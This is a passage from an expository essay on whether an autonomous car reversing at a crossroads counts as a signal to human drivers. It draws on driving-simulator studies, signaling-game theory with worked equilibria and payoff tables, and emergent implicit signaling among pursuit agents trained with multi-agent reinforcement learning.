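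Human drivers usually take a car edging into an intersection as a claim to go next. An attentive driver who slows for the robot may well have taken it that way, although the robot moved to test her. The movement can work as a signal even though nothing in the program corresponds to its meaning.

### What people in the simulator met

Dragan reports that in the original planner's user study, people in a driving simulator behaved in ways that earned the robot significantly more reward than when it treated them as obstacles. This shows that the planner could influence real people as well as simulated ones. However, the robot's reward does not measure what drivers took a maneuver to mean, and an overall figure does not separate the reversal from the merges and lane changes.

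In the companion study, people did encounter a car that backed up at an intersection. Sadigh and colleagues recruited eight licensed drivers aged 21 to 26, who used a steering wheel and pedals in a two-dimensional simulator. In some drives they had to watch the road and avoid collisions, and in others they played a game on a mobile phone. The robot car either only observed the drivers or probed them by nudging toward their lane on a highway, braking in front of them, or inching into an intersection.

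The robot assigned an average probability of 0.66 to the driver being attentive when the person was watching the road and 0.34 when the person was playing the game. Probing brought the estimate closer to the truth in both cases. At the intersection, attentive drivers tended to slow down and not cross when the robot inched forward. When the robot only watched, the two groups' driving was much harder to tell apart.

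The reported test statistics are very large for a study of eight people (F = 3080.3 for attentive against distracted drivers), apparently because the analysis used many moments from each drive. They give little idea of how other drivers would behave. The model of the distracted driver is also weak, because the researchers made it by lowering the learned weights on collision avoidance. It therefore represents someone who cares less about crashing rather than someone who isn't watching the road.

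The reversing happened with the distracted drivers. The car inched forward, stopped when the driver kept coming, and in some cases backed up to make space for her. Sadigh and colleagues attribute the difference in its behavior toward the two groups to the trade-off with safety, which makes the maneuver quite unlike the standard example. A driver playing a phone game is unlikely to notice a signal, and the reason for backing away would have been the same if she had never noticed the car. By the definitions in the previous section, the reversal was at most a cue.

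In the simulator, whether a car reversed depended on its reward function and on its estimate of the person in front of it. It could reverse to get another driver to go or to get out of the way of a driver already coming, and the two movements might look the same from the other car. Popular retellings leave this out. Quanta Magazine, for example, describes backing up as a habit of self-driving cars, which suggests a fixed gesture with a fixed meaning, like a wave.

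### Does the reversing car communicate?

Dragan writes that by backing up to let the person go first, the car was "effectively signaling to the human driver". This counts as signaling in the sense used here only if the car reverses because of the effect reversing will have on the driver, and she responds because the reversal is informative.

As the worked example shows, a planner of this kind reverses the car only because it predicts that the driver will then go.

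Within the model, the driver doesn't receive a message, because she has the robot's complete plan from the start and has nothing left to infer from watching it. She goes because the plan leaves her more room, much as she would go when a barrier lifted. Dragan's handover experiment makes the point clearer because it uses nearly the same mathematics. The robot arm also chose its grasp for its effect on the person, yet hardly anyone would call the angle at which it held out a mug a message. Within the program, the extra meter at the intersection is the same kind of thing.

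A real driver at a four-way stop sees only the first few centimeters of the movement and has to guess the rest. The car might be making room, rolling back by accident or straightening up before it pulls out. Even a driver who knew the plan could not rely on it, because the car replans at every step. *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (2023) examines this inference problem in *Stackelberg games*, in which a leader commits to a course of action and a follower responds to it. In its driving experiment, a person approaches a T-intersection where both roads have yield signs, so the signs do not determine who goes first. She has to judge whether an automated car on the through road will stop for her.

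A real driver might set off because she takes the reversal to mean "you go first", or just because there is now enough room. In the worked example, a driver who cares only about space starts once the gap passes 2.5 meters, while one who reads the reversal as yielding could start at 2.2. An experiment could separate these explanations by comparing a car that backs up from 2 meters to 3 with one that has been standing at 3 meters. If people set off equally readily for both, the space explains their behavior. If they set off sooner for the reversing car, they are getting information from the movement.

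Even if they do go sooner, one might object that the planner got the right result for the wrong reason, since it chose the reversal for the room it would make. Similarly, a host might open a window late at night, expecting the cold to drive the guests home, but they take it as a hint and leave before they feel any draft. The host acted to make them leave, and they left because of what they inferred from the open window. Both conditions hold, but only by luck. The connection would be firmer if engineers kept a planner in use because drivers read its movements correctly. The information in the reversal would then help explain why cars kept reversing.

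Dragan discusses the reversing car separately from communication. The car appears under models in which the person already knows what the robot will do. Communication comes later, under models in which the robot's actions change a person's beliefs and those beliefs change what she does, as when a robot arm exaggerates its reach to make its goal clear. For this kind of communication, Dragan acknowledges, "we modify the robot's objective to explicitly incentivize communication". Dragan's group was still trying to get communication to emerge from the robot's ordinary reward.

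The 2016 program influenced the people in the other cars with a maneuver nobody had designed. The maneuver also counts as communication only if those people inferred something from it, and the planner would have chosen the same reversal whether or not they did.

### Later tests with human drivers

The accuracy of the planner's predictions depends on its model of the driver, and researchers often test planners on simulated people who obey a similar model. In the companion paper's simulations, the human car followed the same reward-maximizing rule that the robot assumed. In *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021) replicated an existing controller's driver model, which was based on inverse reinforcement learning, and compared it with natural human driving. The model showed the correct tactical behavior,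 roughly the right choice of maneuver, in 40 percent of its predictions, and its finer control of the car did not match the human data either.

A maneuver can be worthwhile even if the robot's model of drivers is inaccurate. In the worked example, reversing is worthwhile on average as long as more than a third of the drivers who would otherwise wait respond by going. The robot could misjudge most of them and still benefit on average, which is another reason not to treat a high reward as evidence that drivers understood the robot.

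In the most informative recent test, reported in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) had the Sadigh group's controller merge on a simulated highway with people wearing virtual-reality headsets. They criticize the original evaluation because it had eight participants, used a top-down view, and relied on averaged trajectories and coarse outcomes such as who yielded. For their own test, they adapted the controller to a more realistic simulation of a car and retuned its reward weights.

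Twenty people, mostly students and researchers at Delft University of Technology, took part in pairs. Each drove 40 trials, half against the other participant and half against the controller, sometimes starting on the highway and sometimes on the ramp. The researchers told them they would drive only against each other. Participants wore noise-canceling headphones and could not talk, so they could judge the other driver only by how the other car moved.

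The controller did nearly as well as a human driver by the usual engineering measures. Participants had 11 collisions in 400 trials with the controller and 3 in 400 with a person. This gap was not statistically significant, though with so few collisions the test could easily have missed a real difference. Whether the partner was the controller or a person significantly affected who went first only when the participant was merging (p = 0.024).

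The drivers' experience differed more. Drivers in both lanes looked at the other car for significantly longer when the controller was driving it, and they reported feeling safe less often at the end of the merge. Afterward, 13 of the 20 said that cars of different colors had behaved differently, although they didn't know that the colors distinguished machines from people. One participant wrote that the green car "didn't know what he wanted to do". Others called the automated cars aggressive or unpredictable.

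Participants may have looked longer because real drivers have to work out a plan that the modeled driver already knows, but they also complained of abrupt changes of speed, which would attract attention anyway. The headsets showed no rear-view mirrors and tired people out, and the questionnaire's mention of colors may have prompted some to report differences. Still, these participants believed they were facing another person and tried to interpret the car's movements as a person's, which many found hard.

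The experiment is stronger evidence for the planner than for the signal. It shows that a controller of this type can usually complete a merge with an unsuspecting human, but it doesn't test reversing as a signal, because drivers don't reverse to let others through in a highway merge. The controller's influence may also weaken with repeated encounters. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025), drivers were more likely to pass a car meant to slow them in their last encounter than in their first.

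Scarì and colleagues also asked the 13 who had noticed a difference how they reacted to it. Five said they took the initiative, for example by speeding up to merge ahead of the automated car. Seven said they became more cautious, keeping a larger distance from the car or waiting for it to act. A planner that uses one reward function for every driver would predict the same response from both groups.

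## When an action has a stable meaning: signaling games

The 2016 planner models a driver who already knows the car's whole plan, so she never has to infer what a movement means. A real driver who sees a car roll backward has to infer what kind of car does that. Her inference depends on which cars reverse, and whether a car has reason to reverse depends on how drivers respond. Game theorists study this circular dependence with *signaling games*, in which a sender with private information acts, and a receiver sees the action and then responds. An action's meaning is stable if neither the sender nor the receiver can do better by changing its behavior alone.

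### Lewis's signaling game and the idea of convention

The philosopher David Lewis introduced signaling games in 1969 to explain how signs could acquire meanings without anyone first agreeing on them in words. Bertrand Russell had already mocked the idea of such an agreement, which would need "a parliament of hitherto speechless elders" to decide what to call a cow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) retells Lewis's example from the American Revolution. A church sexton can see whether the British soldiers are staying home, coming by land or coming by sea. Paul Revere can't see them, but he has to decide whether to go home or spread a warning, and which warning to spread. The sexton hangs zero, one or two lanterns in the belfry. Both men want Revere to respond correctly to what the soldiers are doing, and the lanterns would work just as well if one meant "by sea"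 and two meant "by land".

*Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* (Skyrms, 2008) describes the game in its simplest form. Chance picks one of several states. The sender sees the state and chooses a signal, and the receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Each state has one correct act, and both players score 1 if the receiver chooses it and 0 otherwise. A pair of strategies that always produces the correct act is a *signaling system*. With three states, three signals and three acts, there are six such systems, one for each way of assigning a different signal to each state.

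In everyday terms, a *convention* is a shared pairing of actions with meanings that holds because each party expects the others to follow it, where another pairing could have served. Lewis's definition is stricter. A regularity in what people do in a recurring situation is a convention if it is common knowledge among them that:

1. everyone conforms to it;
2. everyone expects everyone else to conform;
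3. everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
4. everyone prefers general conformity, provided that at least all but one conform;
5. everyone would also prefer general conformity to some other, incompatible regularity, if at least all but one followed that one instead.

"Common knowledge" means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The last condition in Lewis's definition makes conventions arbitrary. Drivers in the United States keep to the right because the others do, and they would keep to the left if the others did. *Convention for One* (2026) says Lewis's account is arguably still the received view in philosophy, but argues that a single person can also have conventions, which coordinate her past and future selves.

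### A game at a crossroads

A self-driving car and a human driver meet at a crossroads. The car is either yielding or going, with even odds, and the driver cannot tell which. Game theorists call this private information the sender's *type*. The car can reverse slightly or stay put, and the driver then goes or waits. The payoffs are invented:

| | Driver goes | Driver waits |
|---|---|---|
| Yielding car | Car 3, driver 2 | Car 0, driver 0 |
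| Going car | Car −10, driver −10 | Car 0, driver 0 |

Reversing lowers the car's payoff by 1, whichever type it is, because of the lost time. For now, reversing has no other effect, so it doesn't make the driver any safer.

Her best response depends on $p$, the probability she assigns to the car's yielding. Going is worth

$$2p - 10(1-p) = 12p - 10$$

to her, which is better than waiting only if $p$ exceeds 10/12, or about 0.83. At even odds, going is worth −4, so a driver who learns nothing waits. A movement that merely makes yielding somewhat more likely won't change what she does.

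### Separating, pooling and partial pooling

In an *equilibrium* of a signaling game, each party's strategy is a best response to the other's, and the receiver's beliefs follow from the sender's strategy by Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule doesn't apply to an action that no type ever takes, so the definition doesn't restrict what the receiver believes after seeing one. An equilibrium is *separating* if different types act differently, so that the action reveals the type. It is *pooling* if all types act alike, so that the receiver learns nothing from the action. In *partial pooling*, the action reveals only some information about the type.

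The crossroads game has three equilibria in which nobody acts at random:

| Equilibrium | Yielding car | Going car | Driver after a reversal | Driver otherwise | Average payoff to car and driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go-ahead | Reverses | Stays put | Goes | Waits | 1 and 1 |
| Standstill | Stays put | Stays put | Waits | Waits | 0 and 0 |
| Warning | Stays put | Reverses | Waits | Goes | 1 and 1 |

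In the go-ahead equilibrium, reversing means "you go". The yielding car gets 3 − 1 = 2 by reversing, compared with 0 if it stayed put. The going car gets 0 by not reversing. If it reversed, the driver would move into its path and the car would get −11. The driver gets 2 by going after a reversal, and she avoids a crash by waiting when the car doesn't reverse.

In the standstill, the driver waits whatever the car does, so a car that reversed would lose 1 and gain nothing. She is right to wait when the car stays put, because the chance that it is yielding is only 50 percent. The equilibrium also requires her to wait if a car reverses, so she must then believe the chance that it is yielding is at most 83 percent. She never sees evidence against this belief, because no car reverses.

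In the warning equilibrium, reversing means "I am going", much as a person might step back to take a run-up. The going car loses 1 by reversing to make the driver wait, which is better than losing 10. The yielding car gets 3 by doing nothing. If it reversed, the driver would wait and the car would get −1. The driver's responses are again the best available. Both separating equilibria give each party an average of 1, so the payoffs give no reason to expect one meaning over the other.

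The game also has a partial pooling equilibrium, in which the parties randomize. Yielding cars stay put, and going cars reverse 80 percent of the time. The driver waits after a reversal and goes one time in ten when the car stays put. Out of 100 encounters, 50 yielding cars and 10 going cars stay put, so a car that stays put has a 10/12 chance of yielding, which leaves the driver indifferent. A going car is indifferent too, because it loses 1 by reversing and an average of 1 by staying put and risking a crash. This equilibrium is unstable. If drivers went slightly more often, going cars would do better by always reversing, which would make it safer to go when a car stayed put, until everyone reached the warning equilibrium. If drivers went slightly less often, going cars would do better by always staying put, which would make it riskier for drivers to go, until everyone reached the standstill.

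With three or more states, partial pooling can occur even if neither player randomizes. Suppose the sexton hung two lanterns whether the soldiers came by land or by sea, and never hung just one. Revere would know they were coming and would warn people about the more likely route. If Revere would respond to one lantern as he does to two, the sexton would gain nothing by hanging just one.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

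A message is *cheap talk* if sending it does not itself lower the sender's payoff or commit the sender to anything. Whether such a message is believable depends on what the parties want. At the crossroads, a car that intends to yield gains if the driver goes, and a car that intends to go loses if she does, so the car's interests agree with hers in both cases. A car that intends to go has no reason to pretend to yield, so a cheap-talk signal, such as a lamp, could convey the message as reliably as reversing.

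When interests diverge somewhat, free messages become vague. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes a sender who observes a quantity and a receiver whose response affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender reports only which of several ranges the quantity falls in. Suppose the quantity is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the receiver wants to match it, and the sender would like a response 0.05 higher. Their messages can then distinguish at most three ranges: below 0.13, from 0.13 to 0.47, and above 0.47. If the sender tried to be more precise, it would have a reason to exaggerate. There is always an equilibrium in which the receiver ignores the messages, and when the conflict of interest is large enough, it is the only one.

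The economist Michael Spence studied how costs can keep signals honest when interests conflict. In his best-known example, workers know their own ability but employers do not. Suppose able workers produce 10, others produce 0, and employers pay each worker what they expect her to produce, so everyone wants to pass as able. If a unit of education costs able workers 1 and the others 2, employers can treat any fixed amount between 5 and 10 units as proof of ability. Able workers gain by acquiring that much, while the others would have to spend at least the 10 they would earn. Education can then distinguish the workers even if it teaches them nothing useful. Spence (2001), in *Signaling in Retrospect and the Informational Structure of Markets*, remarks that signals are not very complicated when both parties want accurate information to pass between them, but that incentives in markets usually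 align imperfectly.

Reversing at the crossroads lowers the payoff of both types of car by the same amount, so it doesn't work as a signal the way education does. The types act differently because they want different responses from the driver. The size of the reduction only limits when signaling is worthwhile. A yielding car in the go-ahead equilibrium would stop reversing if the reduction were more than 3, while a going car in the warning equilibrium would keep reversing at any reduction up to 10.

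Traffic would be closer to Spence's case if every car gained from making others wait. Cars that could easily stop would then edge forward as if they couldn't, and drivers would learn to discount that movement.

### Ruling out the standstill

The standstill depends on the driver's belief that a going car might reverse, even though a going car could only lose by reversing. This belief makes her wait after a reversal. In *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (1987), In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed restrictions on what receivers may believe about actions that nobody takes in equilibrium. The best known, the *intuitive criterion*, compares each type's equilibrium payoff with the most that type could get from the unexpected action if the receiver responded as favorably as she reasonably could. If the type would still be worse off, the receiver should assign it probability zero after seeing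 the action. The equilibrium fails if some remaining type would then want to take the action.

Both types of car get 0 in the standstill. The most a going car could get from reversing is −1, if the driver waits. A yielding car could get 2, if she goes. She should therefore conclude that a reversing car is yielding, and go. The yielding car then gains by reversing, so the criterion eliminates the standstill.

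The criterion doesn't eliminate the warning equilibrium, even though reversing means the opposite there, because it restricts only beliefs about actions that nobody takes. In that equilibrium some cars reverse and others stay put, so the driver has seen both actions and Bayes' rule determines her beliefs about both. Her belief that a reversing car is going may look strange to an outsider, but it is correct in that population.

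The argument against the standstill also works only if reversing reduces a car's payoff. If signaling did not reduce the payoff, a going car could signal and still get 0, its equilibrium payoff, so the driver could not rule out that the signaling car was a going car. A standstill between cars that signal with lamps, which does not reduce their payoff, would therefore pass the test.

The criterion also assumes that the driver knows what both types of car gain and lose, and can use this to interpret a movement she has never seen. MIT OpenCourseWare's 2024 lecture notes on signaling list alternatives that avoid some of the criticism. One assumes that receivers see actions imperfectly, so no observation is completely unexpected. Another derives the meaning of rare actions from how people learn before they reach equilibrium. Both seem to fit traffic better, since a driver may mistake a bump in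 the road for a reversal and has usually seen cars do odd things.

### Reaching a signaling system without a designer

An equilibrium may be stable once a population reaches it, but somebody or something still has to get the population there. Skyrms studies this with the *replicator dynamics*, in which a strategy spreads in proportion to how much better it does than average:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,[W(S_i) - W(S)]$$

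Here $x_i$ is the share of the population that uses strategy $S_i$, $W(S_i)$ is its payoff and $W(S)$ is the average payoff. The model doesn't require players to understand the game. The equation originally described natural selection, but it also describes people who imitate whoever does well. It is also a limiting case of reinforcement learning, so its results bear on machines that train together.

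In the simplest version of Lewis's game, with two equally likely states, almost every starting point leads to a signaling system. Small accidental differences in how senders act give receivers a reason to respond differently, which rewards the senders for making the differences larger. The starting point determines which system the population reaches.

The result is less reliable when one state is much more common than the other. Receivers can then do fairly well by always choosing the act that suits the common state. Once they ignore the signals, senders have no reason to choose them carefully, and a population that starts close enough to this pattern stays in it. Skyrms notes that unequal stakes matter too. In the crossroads game, a driver who goes at the wrong time loses five times as much as she gains by going at the right time, which favors drivers who always wait.

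With three equally likely states, populations no longer get stuck in complete pooling, but some end in partial pooling like that in the lantern example. In simulations, the share of starting points that lead there is not negligible. Huttegger (2007), in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning*, also finds that partial communication evolves with positive probability, and argues that evolution explains the emergence of simple signals better than rational choice does.

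Skyrms finds that a little random variation can help a signal acquire meaning. If some individuals keep trying other strategies, the many forms of pooling collapse into one, which may be unstable, depending on how unequal the odds are. In the crossroads standstill, a driver loses nothing by changing what she would do after a reversal, because no car reverses. If more than a third of drivers happened to become willing to go after a reversal, a yielding car would gain by reversing (at exactly a third, the expected gain of 3 × 1/3 equals the loss of 1), and the go-ahead meaning could then spread.

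Skyrms shows that the effort of paying attention to signals can block this escape. In one of his examples, one state has a probability of 1/3, sending one of the signals lowers the sender's payoff by 0.3 while the other doesn't lower it, and paying attention to signals lowers the receiver's payoff by 0.1. Both players score 1 for a correct act, as before. Keeping quiet and ignoring signals is then a strict equilibrium, meaning that anyone who deviates alone does worse, and populations near it move toward it. The equivalent in traffic would be drivers who don't watch for slight movements and cars that therefore have no reason to make them.

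### Physical effects that anchor a meaning

So far, reversing has been only a signal, but it also makes room, as in the planner's calculation. Suppose reversing makes it completely safe for the driver to go, so that going after a reversal gives her a payoff of 2 whatever the car's type, while the car's payoffs stay the same.

The driver now goes after any reversal, because 2 is more than 0. This rules out the warning equilibrium, because she would go even if a going car reversed to make her wait. It also rules out the standstill, because a yielding car is sure to get 2 by reversing. It therefore reverses, and a car that stays put must be going. Only the go-ahead equilibrium remains. A loss of 10 may be too large for a going car whose reversal has prevented a crash. If the car lost only its turn, there could be another equilibrium in which going cars back away from drivers who would otherwise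 hit them. The driver would still go after a reversal in that equilibrium.

Some meanings are therefore *anchored*, which means the action's physical effect gives the receiver a reason to respond in one way and so excludes the opposite meaning. Edging forward is anchored because it takes up the space another driver would need. Other meanings, such as that of a blue lamp, are *arbitrary*, because the same signal could have meant the opposite if people had come to expect that.

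Most real reversals make going safer without removing the danger. Suppose that after a going car reverses, it is safe for the driver to go in a fraction $s$ of cases. Going when she is certain that the car is going is then worth

$$2s - 10(1-s) = 12s - 10$$

so she waits unless $s$ exceeds 0.83, the same threshold as before. Below that, "reversing means wait" remains a possible convention. But even a partial effect makes the go-ahead meaning easier to establish. At $s = 0.5$, she needs to be only 67 percent sure that a reversing car is yielding, instead of 83 percent.

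Penalties to the sender do not fix a meaning in the same way. Skyrms considers a game in which each signal carries no penalty in one state and lowers the sender's payoff by 0.3 in the other. This removes the pooling equilibrium from his earlier example, but both signaling systems remain stable, including the one in which senders always use the penalized signal. A movement that comes easily to a yielding car could therefore still end up meaning "I am going". To exclude that meaning, the movement has to change what is good for the receiver, or lower a going car's payoff by more than being misunderstood would.

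When a reversal makes it safe for the driver to go whatever the car's type, she no longer needs to know the type, so the car may be influencing her rather than communicating with her. Physical effects make a response reliable partly by reducing the need for the information. An anchored movement can still inform her while it is under way, before it has created the extra room.

The distinction also helps explain which signals the 2016 planner could find. Its modeled driver responds only to other cars' positions, so the planner can find that backing up encourages the driver to go, but not that a blue lamp or a pointless wiggle would have the same effect in a town where people had learned to read it as a signal to go.

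Arbitrariness can also vary by degree. O'Connor (2020), in *Measuring Conventionality*, starts with a population in which two people earn points if they choose the same option. If both options are worth the same, the population settles on whichever one more than half of its members already use. If one option is worth 50 times as much, the population settles on the other from only 2 percent of starting points. O'Connor treats these shares as probabilities and measures arbitrariness by their entropy, the same formula used earlier for the robot's uncertainty about a driver's type. Two equally likely conventions give 1 bit, while a 98-to-2 split gives about 0.14 bits. A fully anchored reversal gives zero, because only one outcome is possible. The word "fork" is far more arbitrary than driving on the right, because a great many other words would have worked. As O'Connor acknowledges, the result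 depends on what counts as an alternative. "Reverse to yield" looks more arbitrary if the alternatives include all the other movements a car could have used.

### People do not compute equilibria

Dragan chose not to model drivers as players who solve the game, partly because people do not make everyday decisions this way. This is surely true of anyone deciding in two seconds whether to cross. But the evolutionary models do not require anyone to solve the game. They treat an equilibrium as the point where imitation or trial and error stops, so people can reach one without calculating it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites laboratory experiments by Justin Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues in which people playing small signaling games behaved much as the replicator dynamics predicts. Other experiments fit better with a model in which people reason about their partners and develop conventions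 with particular individuals.

Another option is to give up equilibrium and assume that people reason only a few steps ahead. In *level-k* models, a level-0 agent follows a fixed policy, a level-1 agent responds to level-0 agents, and so on. *Pride and Prejudice* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) models lane changes this way. The receiving driver interprets the other driver's movement by considering how likely he would be to make it if he assumed that she would keep her speed. The other driver reasons one level higher and chooses his movement with this interpretation in mind.

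The same reasoning can give reversing a meaning at the crossroads. Suppose that a car is equally likely to be yielding or going, and that cars paying no attention to the driver roll back a little 20 percent of the time when yielding and 2 percent of the time when going. A driver who has noticed this is 91 percent sure that a reversing car is yielding, so she goes. A planner that predicts her reaction now has a reason to reverse whenever the car is yielding. This turns the cue into a signal and selects the meaning "go ahead" without anyone computing an equilibrium. If going cars rolled back 5 percent of the time, she would be only 80 percent sure and would wait. For her to go, the movement must be more than five times as common among yielding cars as among going cars.

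Li and colleagues fitted their model to recordings of real traffic. It predicted mandatory lane changes with up to 20 percent less error than a model without communication. This supports treating lane changes as communication, but neither model assumed equilibrium, so the comparison doesn't show whether drivers' behavior is closer to level-k reasoning or to equilibrium. The fitted rewards also gave more weight to finding out about the other driver, which a game with a single informed sender leaves out, than to expressing one's own intentions.

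### There are too many equilibria

A theory that allows a reversal to mean either "you go" or "I am going" does not predict which it will mean. This was another of Dragan's reasons for not solving the game. Restrictions on beliefs remove only some of the equilibria. Game theorists once hoped that pure reasoning could select a single equilibrium in every game, but few still pursue this. For example, two people who want to meet at one of two equally good restaurants cannot work out which one to go to by reasoning alone.

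People still manage to coordinate, often because one option stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would meet a friend in New York if they could not communicate, and most chose Grand Central Station at noon. Lewis thought that conventions often start this way and that precedent then reinforces them. Skyrms replied that which signaling system emerges is "a matter of chance, not of salience". The two views are easier to reconcile for movements than for words, because the physical effect of a car's movement can make one meaning stand out and also start a population closer to adopting it.

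Payoffs can also help in choosing between the two meanings. If 70 percent of cars were yielding, the car's average payoff would be 1.8 in the warning equilibrium and 1.4 in the go-ahead equilibrium, because fewer cars would lower their payoff by reversing in the warning equilibrium. Designers who could choose a convention would therefore have a reason to reserve reversing for the rarer case. Both meanings would still be stable, though, and a population that had already settled on the one with the lower payoff would have no easy way to switch.

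The objection is therefore correct about arbitrary signals. For these, the theory gives the possible meanings, but somebody has to observe which one people use, and it could differ between two towns. The objection is weaker for anchored signals, which may have only one possible meaning.

### A new machine has no shared history with people

Lewis's conventions require common knowledge, and there is very little of it between people and a self-driving car introduced last month. Drivers don't know when or why it reverses, and its planner may not represent what they expect. Some philosophers think Lewis's requirement is too strong. Tyler Burge argues that people can follow a convention without realizing there is an alternative, and Ruth Millikan requires only that people reproduce a pattern mainly because of precedent. On either view, a machine could take part in a convention, but it would still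 need a precedent.

An automated car's movements can have a stable meaning because human drivers already respond to cars that creep, brake or hang back. People can also learn what a particular machine does. In *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?*, a pedestrian decides whether to cross at the same moment as an automated car decides whether to stop, so she has no movement to interpret. She estimates how often the car stops from earlier encounters and waits for it if the estimate exceeds one half. This works because the manufacturer fixed the car's strategy before putting it on the road.

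At the crossroads, learning could be fairly quick. Suppose a driver starts with no idea how often reversing cars yield and treats every rate as equally likely. After $n$ reversals, all by cars that yielded, she puts the chance that the next one will yield at

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

which first exceeds 0.83 after five encounters. She can gather this evidence safely, by waiting and watching what the car does next. If one of the reversing cars turns out to be going, she needs eleven encounters in all.

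This calculation assumes that she knows which encounters to count. The economist Robert Sugden objects to learning models in general, arguing that people can extend the same past experience in many ways and so need shared standards for what counts as a pattern. A driver who has seen five reversals might draw a conclusion about all self-driving cars, about one manufacturer's cars, or only about cars at four-way stops. A car's strategy can also change. If a software update alters when the car reverses, what she learned about the old version can mislead her about the new one.

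## Signals that arise when AI agents are trained together

In *multi-agent reinforcement learning*, several agents learn at once in a shared environment, and each one's reward depends partly on what the others do. Unlike a person meeting a new self-driving car, these agents have a shared history, built up over millions of simulated encounters. Even without a message channel, they can see each other move, and they can learn to infer from another agent's movement what it knows or is about to do.

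### How training turns a move into a signal

Suppose two warehouse robots, a scout and a carrier, have to collect a parcel that is equally likely to be in the left or the right aisle. The scout sees the parcel, but the carrier sees only the scout. Both receive a reward of 1 if the carrier enters the correct aisle and 0 otherwise. At first the carrier picks an aisle at random, so their average reward is 0.5 whatever the scout does.

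Suppose the scout happens to drift toward the parcel's side 60 percent of the time. A carrier that follows the drift is right 60 percent of the time, so training makes it follow more often. Once it follows 80 percent of the time, the pair earns an average of 0.8 when the scout drifts toward the parcel and 0.2 when it drifts away. Training then makes the scout drift toward the parcel more often, which makes following the drift even more rewarding. The drift began as a cue, but it now occurs because of its effect on the carrier. If the scout had at first drifted away from the parcel more often, the drift would have come to mean that the parcel was on the opposite side.

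Many learning algorithms produce this loop through the *policy gradient*, the direction in which they adjust a policy:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, Q^{\pi}(s,a)\right]$$

Here $J$ is the expected total reward, $\theta$ is the set of adjustable numbers in the neural network, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $Q$ is the reward the agent can expect afterward. Roughly, each update shifts probability toward actions with a higher $Q$. The scout's $Q$ for drifting toward the parcel depends on how the carrier currently responds to the drift. The algorithm can therefore reinforce a signal without a term for messages or beliefs.

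The loop can also fail to start, because training may remove the drift before the carrier learns to use it. A scout that goes straight and leaves the carrier to guess still earns 0.5, so if drifting lowers the reward by 0.1, it is worthwhile only when the carrier follows more than 60 percent of the time.

Researchers have seen agents communicate through movement in simulation since at least 2017, when Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel found that agents without a language channel pointed and guided each other instead. In 2019, Natasha Jaques and colleagues gave agents an extra reward for influencing others' actions. One of these agents moved only when it was pursuing apples, so others could tell from its movement that there were apples outside their view. The researchers had not specified this code. In *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling* (2022), Grupen, Lee and Selman classify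 learned gestures as explicit communication and look instead for signals in agents' ordinary positions, without any reward for influence.

### Pursuers slower than their prey

In the simulation, three pursuers chase one evader across a flat surface whose opposite edges connect, so the evader can't be cornered and can't run away forever. Each pursuer sees every agent's position and heading, and chooses only which direction to move. It gets a reward of 50 for a capture and loses 0.1 for every time step without one. The pursuers learn separately, each with its own network.

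The evader doesn't learn. It chooses the heading $\theta_e$ that minimizes

$$U(\theta_e) = \sum_i \frac{1}{r_i}\cos(\theta_e - \tilde{\theta}_i)$$

where $r_i$ is the distance to pursuer $i$ and $\tilde{\theta}_i$ is the direction in which that pursuer lies. It therefore flees toward the largest gap and gives more weight to closer pursuers. With pursuers at equal distances to the east, north and west, it runs south.

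Grupen and colleagues made the pursuers slower than the evader so that they had to work together, since faster pursuers can catch it by running straight at it. But slow pursuers that start with random behavior almost never catch the evader, so they have almost no successes to learn from. The researchers solved this with a *curriculum*, a sequence of increasingly difficult tasks, in which the pursuers' speed fell in steps from 1.2 times the evader's to 0.4 times. At the start, the pursuers also followed a simple rule of heading straight for the evader, which gave them examples of successful captures. Training needed both the rule and the gradual slowdown. Without the rule, the pursuers made occasional captures but did not improve, and pursuers trained only at 0.7 times the evader's speed learned nothing.

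Grupen and colleagues compared the trained team with three others:

| Team | Can pursuers react to each other? | Result as pursuers get slower |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy: each runs straight at the evader | No | Success drops once speeds are equal |
| Same training, but teammates invisible | No, but they can learn fixed roles | Fails at 0.8 of the evader's speed |
| Pincer: a hand-written encirclement that uses the evader's formula | Yes | Fails at 0.8 |
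| Full training | Yes | Still succeeds at 0.5 |

The most useful comparison is with the team whose members had the same training but couldn't see each other, and it shows that seeing teammates helped. Those members settled into rigid roles and always closed in from the same angles. The fully trained pursuers also had preferred angles, but they adjusted them during the chase and occasionally moved away from the evader to keep the formation together.

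It is less clear whether the pursuers were signaling. Unlike the scout, a pursuer knew nothing about the evader that its teammates didn't, so its movement could reveal only what it would do next. Teammates might interpret a pursuer's move away from the evader as a cue to close a gap, but the move also changes where the evader runs, and they might respond only to that. Such movements are implicit signals in Grupen's broad sense, but under the functional definition they are signals only if the pursuers made them because of how their teammates would interpret them.

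### Counting influence in bits

To measure how much the pursuers responded to each other, Grupen and colleagues used *instantaneous coordination*, a measure from Jaques's work. It is the *mutual information* between one agent's action at one time step and another agent's action at the next, or how much knowing the first reduces uncertainty about the second:

$$I(A_i; A_j) = \sum_{a_i, a_j} P(a_i, a_j)\,\log_2 \frac{P(a_i, a_j)}{P(a_i)\,P(a_j)}$$

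Suppose two pursuers can only turn left or right, and each does so equally often. The second copies the first's previous turn 80 percent of the time. The two matching combinations then each have a probability of 0.4 and the two mismatches 0.1, whereas all four would have 0.25 if the pursuers acted independently. The influence is

$$2 \times 0.4\log_2\frac{0.4}{0.25} + 2 \times 0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.25} \approx 0.54 - 0.26 = 0.28 \text{ bits}$$

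Perfect copying would give 1 bit, and so would always turning the opposite way.

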